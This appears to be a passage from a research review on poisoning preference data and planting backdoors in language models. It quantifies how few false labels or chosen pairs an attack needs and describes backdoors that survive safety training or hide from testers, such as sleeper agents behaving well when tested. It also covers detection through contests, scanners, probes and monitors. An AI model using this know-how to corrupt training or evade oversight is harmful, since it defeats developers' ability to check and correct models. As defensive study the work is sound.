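Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, measured how hard it would be to raise a model's ranking with rigged votes. To avoid distorting the real ranking, they worked on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. The obvious strategy is to vote for the favoured model whenever it appears, but it appears in only about 1% of comparisons because the site has more than 190 models. Min and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which this strategy needed more than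 10,000 votes to raise a low-ranked model by one place and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

The attacker can do better by also using the other 99% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can still affect the favoured model's rank. In the simplest case, a false vote against the model ranked one place above the favoured one brings that model down. Min and colleagues used this approach, with a classifier that recognised the anonymous models by their answers, and could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of rigged votes. In one simulation, a small model climbed 15 places. Adding about 27,000 honest votes had raised it one place.

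Rigging of this kind changes a model's rank but not the model itself. However, developers may also train on the votes. One of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiments was trained on Chatbot Arena data, and a false vote in such a dataset would affect both the ranking and the training. The votes that help most in the ranking might not do much harm in training, though, because the attacker chooses them by which model wrote the answer rather than by its content.

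Poisoning campaigns against AI companies have also begun to appear. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes one that plants faulty text on websites for the companies' crawlers to collect. The campaign does not involve user feedback.

None of these is a confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed language model through RLHF. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, discusses attackers who draw out bad answers and reward them with a thumbs up, but only as a possibility. The nearest real example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which votes helped make a released model worse, but those votes came from users who liked its answers. Outsiders would find a deliberate attack hard to confirm because they would need the developer's record of who voted for what.

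## How many poisoned labels does an attack need?

Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared in the policy once they had poisoned about 2,130 conversations, or 5% of the data. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, the same backdoor would take about 71,000 false labels in a dataset as large as Llama 2's. If it needs a fixed number, about 2,130 would still be enough. That is only 0.15% of the larger dataset, and a few dishonest annotators could supply that many.

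The amount also depends on the training method, the model, and how well the attacker chooses which labels to falsify.

### DPO and PPO compared

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the universal backdoor attack with DPO in place of PPO. They trained three open seven-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) on the same 42,537 preference pairs from Anthropic. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, is enough for the attack to work under DPO, compared with at least 4% under PPO.

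These two figures describe different attackers. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not run PPO themselves but took the 4% from Rando and Tramèr, who had poisoned conversations at random. Their own 0.5% assumes an attacker who picks the most damaging pairs. This attacker trains a model with DPO on the clean data, ranks the pairs by how strongly that model prefers the right answer, then adds the trigger to the top-ranked pairs and reverses their labels. DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to their labels, so the reversed labels have an unusually strong effect.

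The table gives the results for Llama 2 after five passes over the data, with 200 test prompts. The reward gap is how much more harmful a clean reward model rates the answers when the prompt contains the trigger. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Poisoning rate | Reward gap, random pairs | Reward gap, chosen pairs | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
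| 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning randomly chosen pairs had almost no effect at 1% of the data and a clear effect at 4%, so DPO was about as hard to poison this way as PPO. But when the attacker selected which pairs to poison, 0.5% of the data did nearly as much harm as 4% chosen at random. The result was weaker on Mistral, where 0.5% produced a reward gap of only 1.62, though 1% raised it to 4.57.

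There is some evidence that PPO resists this kind of selection. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning the pairs with the widest reward gaps, which did not make their attack more efficient. They suspect that training in two stages, first the reward model and then the policy, protects PPO. That is plausible, but testing it properly would mean running both methods on the same models with the same choice of pairs.

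Few attackers could choose pairs this way. They would need the whole dataset and a copy of the developer's model, and the best pairs differ from model to model. Llama 2's list had almost no overlap with Mistral's or Gemma's. Mistral's and Gemma's top 0.5% had 22% of their pairs in common, so an attacker who had only one of those models could find some of the best pairs for the other. The publisher of a public dataset or the operator of a training platform might be able to select pairs like this. A paid annotator sees only his own assignments, so the figures for random pairs are a better guide to what he could do.

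### Other preference methods

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) tried the same backdoor attack on DPO, KTO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), and questioned the robustness of all four.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested five training methods in *PoisonBench*, a benchmark for attacks on preference data. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's data, with labels reversed on prompts containing a trigger to make the model less helpful or less harmless. A separate reward model then scored the answers. With DPO, the trigger lowered the score by an average of 30.0 points. The drop was 22.7 points with IPO and between 27.6 and 28.6 with the other three methods. One of those three, rDPO, is a version of DPO designed to cope with noisy labels, but it gave almost no protection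 against deliberately reversed ones.

Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO did better because it is less prone than DPO to overfit its training pairs. But IPO also changed the model more on prompts without the trigger, moving the helpfulness score by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO. The comparison did not include PPO or KTO.

### Model size and poisoning rate

In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues used DPO to train 21 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of Anthropic's data to make the models mention a particular company or political subject whenever the trigger appeared. They tried four targets. They used GPT-4o-mini to add the target's name to the preferred answers, so this attacker controls the text as well as the labels.

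The next table shows how far the attack raised the share of triggered answers that mentioned the target, averaged over the four targets.

| Model family | Rise in mentions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.0 (0.5 billion parameters), 29.2 (1.5), 15.7 (3), 31.0 (7), 78.3 (14) |
| OLMo | 9.7 (1 billion), 15.0 (7) |
| Gemma 2 | 10.6 (2 billion), 8.9 (9) |
| Yi 1.5 | 2.3 (6 billion), 0.7 (9) |
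| Llama 2 | 66.9 (7 billion), 12.0 (13) |

Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen 2.5 and OLMo families and less vulnerable in the other three. Fu and colleagues conclude only that size does not by itself protect a model, and the results don't support a stronger claim.

Other details of the attack mattered at least as much as size. At the same poisoning rate, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 mentioned Starbucks 78 percentage points more often in its triggered answers, but Donald Trump only 2 points more often. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a single target, changing only the trigger took the increase from 5 points to 97. A poisoning rate that works for one model, target and trigger is therefore a poor guide to the rate another combination would need.

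A second attack lowered the quality of answers by reversing 5% of the labels in UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset. The models differed less under this attack, with average score drops ranging from 13.1 for the smallest OLMo to 30.9 for the largest Qwen 2.5. Scores for helpfulness and instruction-following fell much more than those for honesty, which never fell by more than 12.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% in the first attack. They found that the logarithm of the frequency $f$ with which a model mentioned the target rose in a straight line with the poisoning rate $r$. For Llama 3 and the carmaker Tesla, the fitted line was

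$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

In Fu and colleagues' formula, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The frequency is 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% when 0.1% of labels are poisoned, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. An attacker who poisoned one label in a thousand would therefore achieve almost nothing, which conflicts with Fu and colleagues' inference that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially.

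The formula is also only a rough guide. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 and the same target, the fitted line gives 6.5% at a rate of 3%, while the main experiment measured a rise of about 65 points at that rate.

### A fixed number or a fixed share?

None of these experiments can show whether an attack's success depends on the number of false labels or their share of the dataset, because raising the share in a dataset of fixed size also raises the number.

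Rando and Tramèr came closest to separating the effect of the number of poisoned labels from the effect of their share of the data. They compared a second PPO pass with a higher poisoning rate and concluded that the rate matters more than the number of exposures. But a second pass repeats the same conversations, so the experiment shows only that repeating false labels is less effective than having more of them. It did not test what would happen if the developer added clean data.

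Under DPO, even the claim that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of exposures is doubtful. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' results for random pairs, the reward gap at a 4% poisoning rate grew from 0.41 after two passes to 3.02 after five. Four passes at 4% and three passes at 5% each train the policy on between 6,300 and 6,900 triggered pairs, but the gap was larger at 4% (3.09) than at 5% (2.26). Differences of this size could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the rate determines the outcome.

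A better test keeps the amount of poison constant and changes the amount of clean data. Hillel and colleagues did something close to this in *LLM Hypnosis*, using false financial news. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 80.7% in the main experiment and 34% before the attack. Halving the number of false votes and cutting the share of poison from 10% to 1% lowered the attack's success rate by less than eight percentage points. But the same attack had failed to change the model's open-ended answers.

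The strongest evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples comes from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and used poisoned documents to plant backdoors in them. Larger models trained on more text, in the proportion earlier research had found best, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, so their share of the largest dataset was about 43 times smaller than their share of the smallest.

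Souly and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which they varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data more widely and spread the poisoned data unevenly through training. They found the same dynamics when they poisoned models during fine-tuning, which is closer to RLHF than pre-training is. But a false label is still a weaker tool than a poisoned document, because it only ranks two answers and doesn't supply the text the model is to imitate.

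### How many false examples can be enough

Nika and colleagues approach the question mathematically. In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with a vector of weights $\omega$. The developer fits $\omega$ to the labels by minimizing the usual loss plus a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|^2$, that discourages large weights. Here $\|\omega\|$ is the length of the vector, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

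Suppose first that there are no honest data, and the attacker submits $n$ copies of one comparison. Let $x$ be the difference in features between the preferred answer and the rejected one, and $z = \omega\cdot x$ the reward gap between them. Training stops where the pull of the examples balances the penalty:

$$n\,\sigma(-z)\,x = \lambda\,\omega$$

Multiplying both sides by $\omega$ turns this into

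$$n\,\frac{z}{1+e^{z}} = \lambda\,\|\omega\|^2$$

The fraction on the left is how much one example contributes, and it never exceeds about 0.28, whatever the attacker writes. An example contributes little if its two answers hardly differ, and also if they differ a great deal, because the model soon fits the label and the example's effect on the weights shrinks. To install a target set of weights $\omega^\dagger$, the attacker therefore needs about $\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2/0.28$ examples, or about 90 when $\lambda = 1$ and the target has length 5.

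Honest data complicate the result. Nika and colleagues prove upper bounds that grow in proportion to the number of honest examples, for RLHF with a reward model and for DPO. An upper bound gives a number that is certainly enough, and the attacker may get by with fewer. Their lower bound, which they prove only for DPO, is roughly

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{0.28}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\| - \sqrt{\epsilon}\Big)^2 - \bar n$$

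Here $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the parameters of the attacker's target policy and the reference model, $\epsilon$ is the error the attacker will tolerate, and $\bar n$ is the number of honest examples. If the first term is 90 and there are 1,000 honest examples, the bound is −910, which any number of poisoned examples satisfies. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes uninformative when the dataset is large. Their theorems do not show that an attacker must add more poison as the dataset grows, although later work sometimes cites them for this.

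Nika and colleagues also conclude that the further the attacker's target is from the reference model, the harder DPO is to poison relative to RLHF with a reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO easier to poison. The results may conflict because Nika and colleagues assume that RLHF finds the best possible policy for the corrupted reward. Their theory therefore doesn't account for the policy rarely writing the harmful answers that training would reinforce, which seems to have protected PPO in practice.

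### How many flips are necessary

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can only reverse existing labels. The paper assumes DPO with a log-linear policy, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of the answer's features, plus a term that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Their result concerns the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the loss changes with each parameter. In this setting, reversing one label shifts the gradient by

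$$\Delta g = o\,\beta\,\Delta\psi$$

where $\Delta\psi$ is the difference between the two answers' features, $o$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which answer the original label favoured, and $\beta$ is the usual penalty weight. The shift is the same whatever the policy has learned so far. A label pulls on the policy in proportion to the probability that the policy currently gives to the opposite choice. Reversing the label removes a pull proportional to $\sigma(-m)$ in one direction and adds a pull proportional to $\sigma(m)$ in the other, where $m$ is the implied reward gap in favour of the labelled answer. These two quantities always sum to one.

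Training ends where the gradient is zero. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the policy the attacker wants. For training to end there, the reversed labels must cancel $g^\dagger$ exactly. No flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$, because the features have length at most 1 and two of them can differ by at most 2. The attacker therefore needs at least

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

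flips. If $\|g^\dagger\| = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 100.

A hundred flips would be enough only if each had the maximum strength and pulled in exactly the right direction. Yang and colleagues give a stricter bound that takes the directions into account. In the extreme case where every flip pulls at right angles to every other, the same attack would need 10,000. This attacker also can't write new comparisons, so there may be no combination of existing labels that works.

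Yang and colleagues observe that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so cancelling a given $g^\dagger$ may take more flips. Pathmanathan and colleagues found experimentally that a smaller $\beta$ made models easier to poison. Both can be true because $g^\dagger$ also depends on $\beta$. Suppose 100 labels compare one pair of answers, with 80 favouring A and 20 favouring B, and an attacker wants the policy to favour B over A by a factor of $e^2$ (about 7.4) relative to the reference model. Ignoring the penalty on large parameters, DPO reaches that policy when the share of labels favouring B is $\sigma(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, that share is 88%, so the attacker must flip 68 labels. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 55%, so the attacker must flip only 35. The smaller $\beta$ reduces each flip's effect on the gradient, but it reduces $g^\dagger$ by more.

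### When honest labels don't bear on the target

The bound also suggests that a larger dataset should help when the added honest labels contradict the attacker's target. The gradient $g^\dagger$ is a sum over all the data, so doubling the number of such labels roughly doubles both $g^\dagger$ and the minimum number of flips. Honest labels unrelated to the target add nothing to $g^\dagger$ in the relevant direction.

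This could reconcile the findings, though it is an inference that none of these studies tested directly. The attacker needs to poison a proportion of the dataset when clean data contradict the target, but a fixed number of poisoned labels can be enough when clean data contain no evidence about it, as may be the case with a secret trigger.

The toy reward model from the discussion of backdoors gives harmlessness an ordinary weight $w$ and an extra weight $v$ that counts only when the prompt contains the trigger. Suppose the two answers in each pair differ by one unit of harmlessness and 80% of honest labels favour the more harmless one, so $w$ is 1.39. An attacker who wants to reverse this preference completely without a trigger must turn the 80 to 20 split into 20 to 80. That means reversing 600 labels out of 1,000, or 60,000 out of 100,000.

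With a trigger, the honest labels say nothing about $v$, and only the penalty on large weights keeps it near zero. To bring the reward gap on triggered prompts to −1.39, the attacker must push $v$ to about −2.77. At that point the model already gives the harmful answer a probability of 80%, so each false label still pulls with a strength of 0.2. The pulls of $n$ false labels balance the penalty when

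$$0.2\,n = 2.77\,\lambda$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this gives 14 false labels, and the answer is practically the same for 1,000 honest labels as for 100,000.

Some of the experiments fit this account well. For attacks without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison 25% of the data even when they chose the most damaging pairs, and that did only as much harm as poisoning 50% at random. With a trigger, poisoning 4% or 5% at random was enough. The near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found is also for backdoors.

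The test questions for the false headline in *LLM Hypnosis* contained no trigger. But the clean examples came from a general preference dataset, which probably contained nothing about an invented piece of financial news, so adding thousands more would do little to contradict the headline. If so, a trigger is only one way for an attacker to find a subject on which honest annotators have given no opinion.

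Rando and Tramèr's results only partly fit this account. Their reward model behaved roughly as the account predicts, since 212 false labels were enough to make it prefer the harmful answer on most triggered prompts. The policy was harder to corrupt, probably in part because what it learns from ordinary prompts during PPO carries over to triggered ones. If so, honest data does weaken the backdoor, and adding more of it should raise the number of false labels the attacker needs. Keeping the 2,130 poisoned conversations and adding clean ones would test this, but Rando and Tramèr did not vary the size of their dataset.

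### From small models to frontier models

Fu and colleagues' largest model has 14 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues' has 13 billion. Model size had a mixed effect in *PoisonBench*, so there is no basis for extending its results to the much larger models that leading companies release. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and left the rest of each model unchanged, which may affect how easily the model can be poisoned.

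The mathematical results depend on fixed features, but training a neural network changes its features. Yang and colleagues show that for more general policies, the effect of flipping a label depends on what the policy has already learned, so an attacker can't add up the effects in advance. Nika and colleagues say it is unclear whether their attacks are possible without the linear assumptions. On real data, Yang and colleagues tested subsets of 50 and 401 comparisons, with attacks of seven and ten flips that they had built so that a solution existed.

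The lowest figures also depend on an unusually well-informed attacker. Yang and colleagues, for example, let the attacker calculate the effect of every label before choosing which to reverse. An outsider attacking a commercial model would usually know neither the other labels nor the value of $\beta$, and would have to submit extra false labels to make up for the many that do nothing.

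## Can human feedback find or remove a backdoor that is already there?

A developer may unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and then continue with further rounds of feedback. For those rounds to undo the damage, people have to notice the bad behaviour and trace it to its cause, and training has to remove it. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version of the model, before the company was sure of the cause.

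### The chance of meeting a trigger

If one conversation in a million contains the trigger and annotators read 100,000 conversations, the chance that they meet it even once is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. For a 95% chance they would have to read about three million conversations, roughly twice the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

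Annotators must also recognise the bad answer. If they do so only half the time, the 10% falls to about 5%. Some backdoors would be hard to recognise. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers simple factual questions, where the trigger makes it agree with whatever answer the user has suggested. Without the trigger, it gets about 88% of the questions right, the same as it would have without the poison. An annotator who believed their own wrong suggestion would be pleased with the triggered answer. The backdoor in *SilentCall* (2026) affects an AI agent, a model that can operate software tools. The trigger makes the agent use a tool in a way the user doesn't see but leaves the written answer unchanged, so an annotator who reads only the answer has no reason to mark it down.

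One in a million is also too high an estimate for a meaningless string that only the attacker knows, because honest people will never type it. Releasing the model to hundreds of millions of users hardly helps, since those who do type the string want the harmful answer and won't click thumbs down. Honest users are much more likely to type other triggers, such as the angry wording in Dutta and colleagues' attack.

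Backdoors can also respond to inputs the attacker didn't intend. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers found that part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Other models required a closer match, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact matches.

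Annotators are more likely to encounter poisoned behaviour that needs no trigger, but it can be hard to recognise. If an attacker has made a model favour one brand of printer, and one conversation in a thousand asks about printers, then 100,000 conversations contain about 100 examples, and annotators will almost certainly see some. But each annotator sees one plausible recommendation, and the bias becomes visible only when someone reads many of these answers together. If the attacker has planted a false fact instead, an annotator has to know the truth or look it up.

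### Backdoors that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor. They planted backdoors through supervised fine-tuning. One model wrote secure code unless the prompt gave a particular year, and then it added security flaws. This was meant to imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors withstood supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

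The reinforcement learning was close to ordinary RLHF. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues used PPO with rewards from a preference model that favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers. The code backdoor remained active after this training. In one configuration, the model inserted flaws slightly more often than before when the trigger was present, which may have been noise or a side effect of the model becoming more capable.

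In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In *Sleeper Agents*, this may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. If so, the models would have stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger, and an annotator might have found the backdoor by chance through such prompts.

A toy policy shows why training on ordinary prompts can leave a backdoor alone. Let $t$ be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the policy complies with a harmful request with probability

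$$p = \sigma(a + b\,t)$$

With $a=-4$ and $b=8$, the policy complies with 1.8% of ordinary harmful requests and 98% of triggered ones. Training on prompts without the trigger can change only $a$. That training would have to push $a$ to $-8$ to reduce compliance on triggered prompts to one half, and at that point the policy would comply with about one ordinary harmful request in 3,000. Well before then, it almost never writes a harmful answer for the reward model to mark down, so it has almost nothing left to learn. A real model doesn't separate the two parameters so neatly, so ordinary safety training may also weaken $b$, probably by very different amounts for different backdoors.

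If the backdoor came from false preference labels, further rounds of training can reinforce it. A developer who reuses all earlier labels in each round, as Meta did for Llama 3's reward model, keeps the attacker's labels too. If prompts containing the trigger also stay in the training set, every new round rewards the policy again for obeying the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors with supervised examples, so their results don't measure this effect.

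A model might also behave well because it infers that it is being trained. Ratings collected during training would then be a poor guide to how it behaves afterwards.

### Poison from pre-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, object that the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* was inserted after pre-training and before safety training, using a large amount of malicious data. Few outsiders could do that. Anyone can put text on the web, however, so Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pre-training data instead.

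They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Then they turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using public data that included Anthropic's preference dataset. They compared these chatbots with others trained the same way on clean data.

| What the attacker wanted | Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
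|---|---|---|
| Gibberish instead of an answer | Yes | Survived, with gibberish in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repetition of the user's or developer's confidential prompt | Yes | Survived, and worked better than a hand-written attack on clean models in models above one billion parameters |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent sign that the models were less safe than clean ones |
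| Preference for a product or belief in a false fact | No | Survived |

The gibberish attack still worked with 0.001% of the data poisoned, a hundredth of the original amount. Without the trigger, those models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues say that safety training overwrote the jailbreak backdoor, in contrast to *Sleeper Agents*. One likely reason is that safety training covered the same subject, since its requests and the attacker's harmful requests both came from Anthropic's dataset. By contrast, safety training probably contained very little about printers or confidential prompts.

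But this is weaker evidence of removal than it first appears, because the jailbreak may never have worked properly. Given the trigger, the seven-billion-parameter model produced incoherent text, while a clean model did not. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on only about 5% of the usual data, weren't capable enough to learn to answer harmful requests coherently. They also had no success rate for the jailbreak before safety training, because it is hard to test on a model that has not yet learned to chat.

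Later papers cite Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments on both sides of the question. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) counts their backdoors among those that survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* lists the study among tests of whether clean fine-tuning removes backdoors.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) suggests that routine training can make a backdoor harder to notice without removing it. The researchers planted backdoors in coding agents, which made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. A short phase of reinforcement learning then repaired most or all of that loss, and on one benchmark the backdoored agent overtook the clean version after only twelve steps. The attack's success rate hardly changed, so training had removed the one symptom that might have made a tester suspicious. The rewards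 came from completing tasks, not from human approval, but the mechanism would be the same. The researchers could also tie a backdoor to one software environment, and its success rate fell to zero when they moved the agent to another. A developer who tested the agent only in the second environment would have concluded that it was clean.

### When further training did remove the backdoor

Repeating safety training can remove some backdoors. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which Cao and colleagues planted jailbreak backdoors with different triggers in Llama 2 chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then repeated the safety training. Some backdoors were nearly useless after one round, while others still worked well after several.

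The backdoors differed in how far the trigger changed the model's internal processing of a request. With the fragile backdoors, the model's middle layers still responded mainly to the harmful request. Safety training acts on that response, so it overwrote the backdoor. In terms of the toy policy, the model had not learned a separate $b$, so lowering $a$ was enough. This also fits the idea that Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak disappeared because safety training covered the same requests. But a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't tell whether it is the fragile kind.

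A more deliberate remedy is to plant a second, harmless backdoor whose trigger the developer knows, then train the model to ignore that trigger in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) reports that a method of this type cut the average success rate of attacks to 4.41% and changed the model's ordinary performance by at most 0.5%.

The method is less predictable than that average suggests. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments with an eight-billion-parameter model that could use tools. Planting the second backdoor erased the original one about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived in whole or in part, or its trigger began to set off the new behaviour. The next step, training the model to ignore the known trigger, removed nearly all of what was left, so that the original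 attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When two to four backdoors had been planted together in one model, planting another erased only about 36% of them.

Huang and colleagues also looked at the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. After successful treatment, the activations for a triggered prompt still showed faint signs that the model had detected the trigger, although its answer was normal. These traces may be harmless, but they mean a normal answer doesn't prove that the association is gone.

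Another method, latent adversarial training, perturbs the model's internal activations during training instead of searching for dangerous prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a targeted version made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

None of these remedies relies on people comparing answers. A developer could use them as a precaution on a model that seems fine, but could not directly check whether they had worked. Huang and colleagues could measure success only because they had planted the original backdoors and knew the triggers.

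### A competition to find the trigger

In 2024 the machine-learning security conference SaTML hosted a contest to find triggers planted through RLHF. The organisers, who included Rando and Tramèr, used the universal jailbreak attack to plant a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results.

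For each model, entrants had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a five-token string has more than $10^{22}$ possible combinations. But the entrants had advantages that a developer may not have. They knew that every model contained a backdoor and what the backdoor did. They had the complete models, Anthropic's harmlessness data and a clean reward model to score the answers. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

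Twelve teams submitted valid entries. Each entry's score was the average reward of the answers, added up over the five models, so a lower score meant more harmful answers.

| Entry | Total score | Share of the real triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third place | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second place | −29.7 | 84% |
| First place | −33.4 | 91% |
| The real triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

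The second-placed entrant found one trigger exactly and missed another by one punctuation mark. At the bottom of the ranking, five teams failed to get the total below zero.

On one model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the real trigger but shared no tokens with it. Such a string counts as a success in the contest but is less useful for tracing a fault. Researchers can also find strings that jailbreak clean models, so a string that produces harmful answers doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

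Both leading entries depended on having five related models. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The five models had started from the same base, so the embeddings that differed most between them were likely to belong to trigger tokens. On four of the models, comparing embeddings cut the winning team's search from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues note that a defender is unlikely to have such a set of models. A developer who keeps a copy of the model from before each round of RLHF could make a similar comparison, though the contest did not test this. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, five times the rate that had been enough in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. A weaker backdoor might change the embeddings less.

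### Scanners, probes and audits

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs neither related models nor knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways, which often makes it reproduce training text. It then picks out fragments that recur in this text and tries them at the start of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to leave three signs: the model processes it almost separately from the question, its answers become less varied, and they differ sharply from its usual ones. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

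It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. Two rival methods did worse on the same models. One of them, which has to be given the target behaviour as input, found none of the backdoors in one family of models.

These are good results, but thirteen clean models are a small sample. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The backdoors had fixed triggers and came from supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the scanner would do on one planted through preference labels, where the attacker doesn't supply the text that the model learns to write. The last step also used a separate test for insecure code,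 so someone has to think of a type of harm before the scanner can confirm it.

Triggers that depend on meaning, such as a topic or a situation, are harder to reconstruct. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports reconstructing them from the model's internals for toy backdoors, but failing in more realistic settings. On two backdoored models made by others, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases related to the trigger, though none of them activated the backdoor. A person could use such phrases as a hint about where to look.

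Another approach is to use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect when the backdoor is triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on sleeper-agent models gave a triggered case a higher score than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, even when the examples used to build the probe revealed nothing about the trigger. A probe could therefore protect a released model when someone uses the trigger, but it will not find the backdoor in testing if the test prompts don't contain the trigger.

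False alarms are a serious problem for this kind of monitoring because triggered conversations are rare. If the trigger occurs once in a million conversations and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each true one. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a monitor that compares a model's answers with safe ones. It caught 85% of the triggered cases and raised no false alarms. But its overall accuracy of 92.5% implies that half the test cases contained the trigger, and the researchers tested only one model, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms in normal use.

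Looking inside the model can also help with tracing. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a trigger made models with one and eight billion parameters switch from English to French or German. The researchers broke the activations down into simpler components called features, some of which separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching off a feature that recognised the trigger did not necessarily stop the behaviour, but removing the features that controlled it could. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, so they were tracing a mechanism rather than searching for an unknown backdoor.

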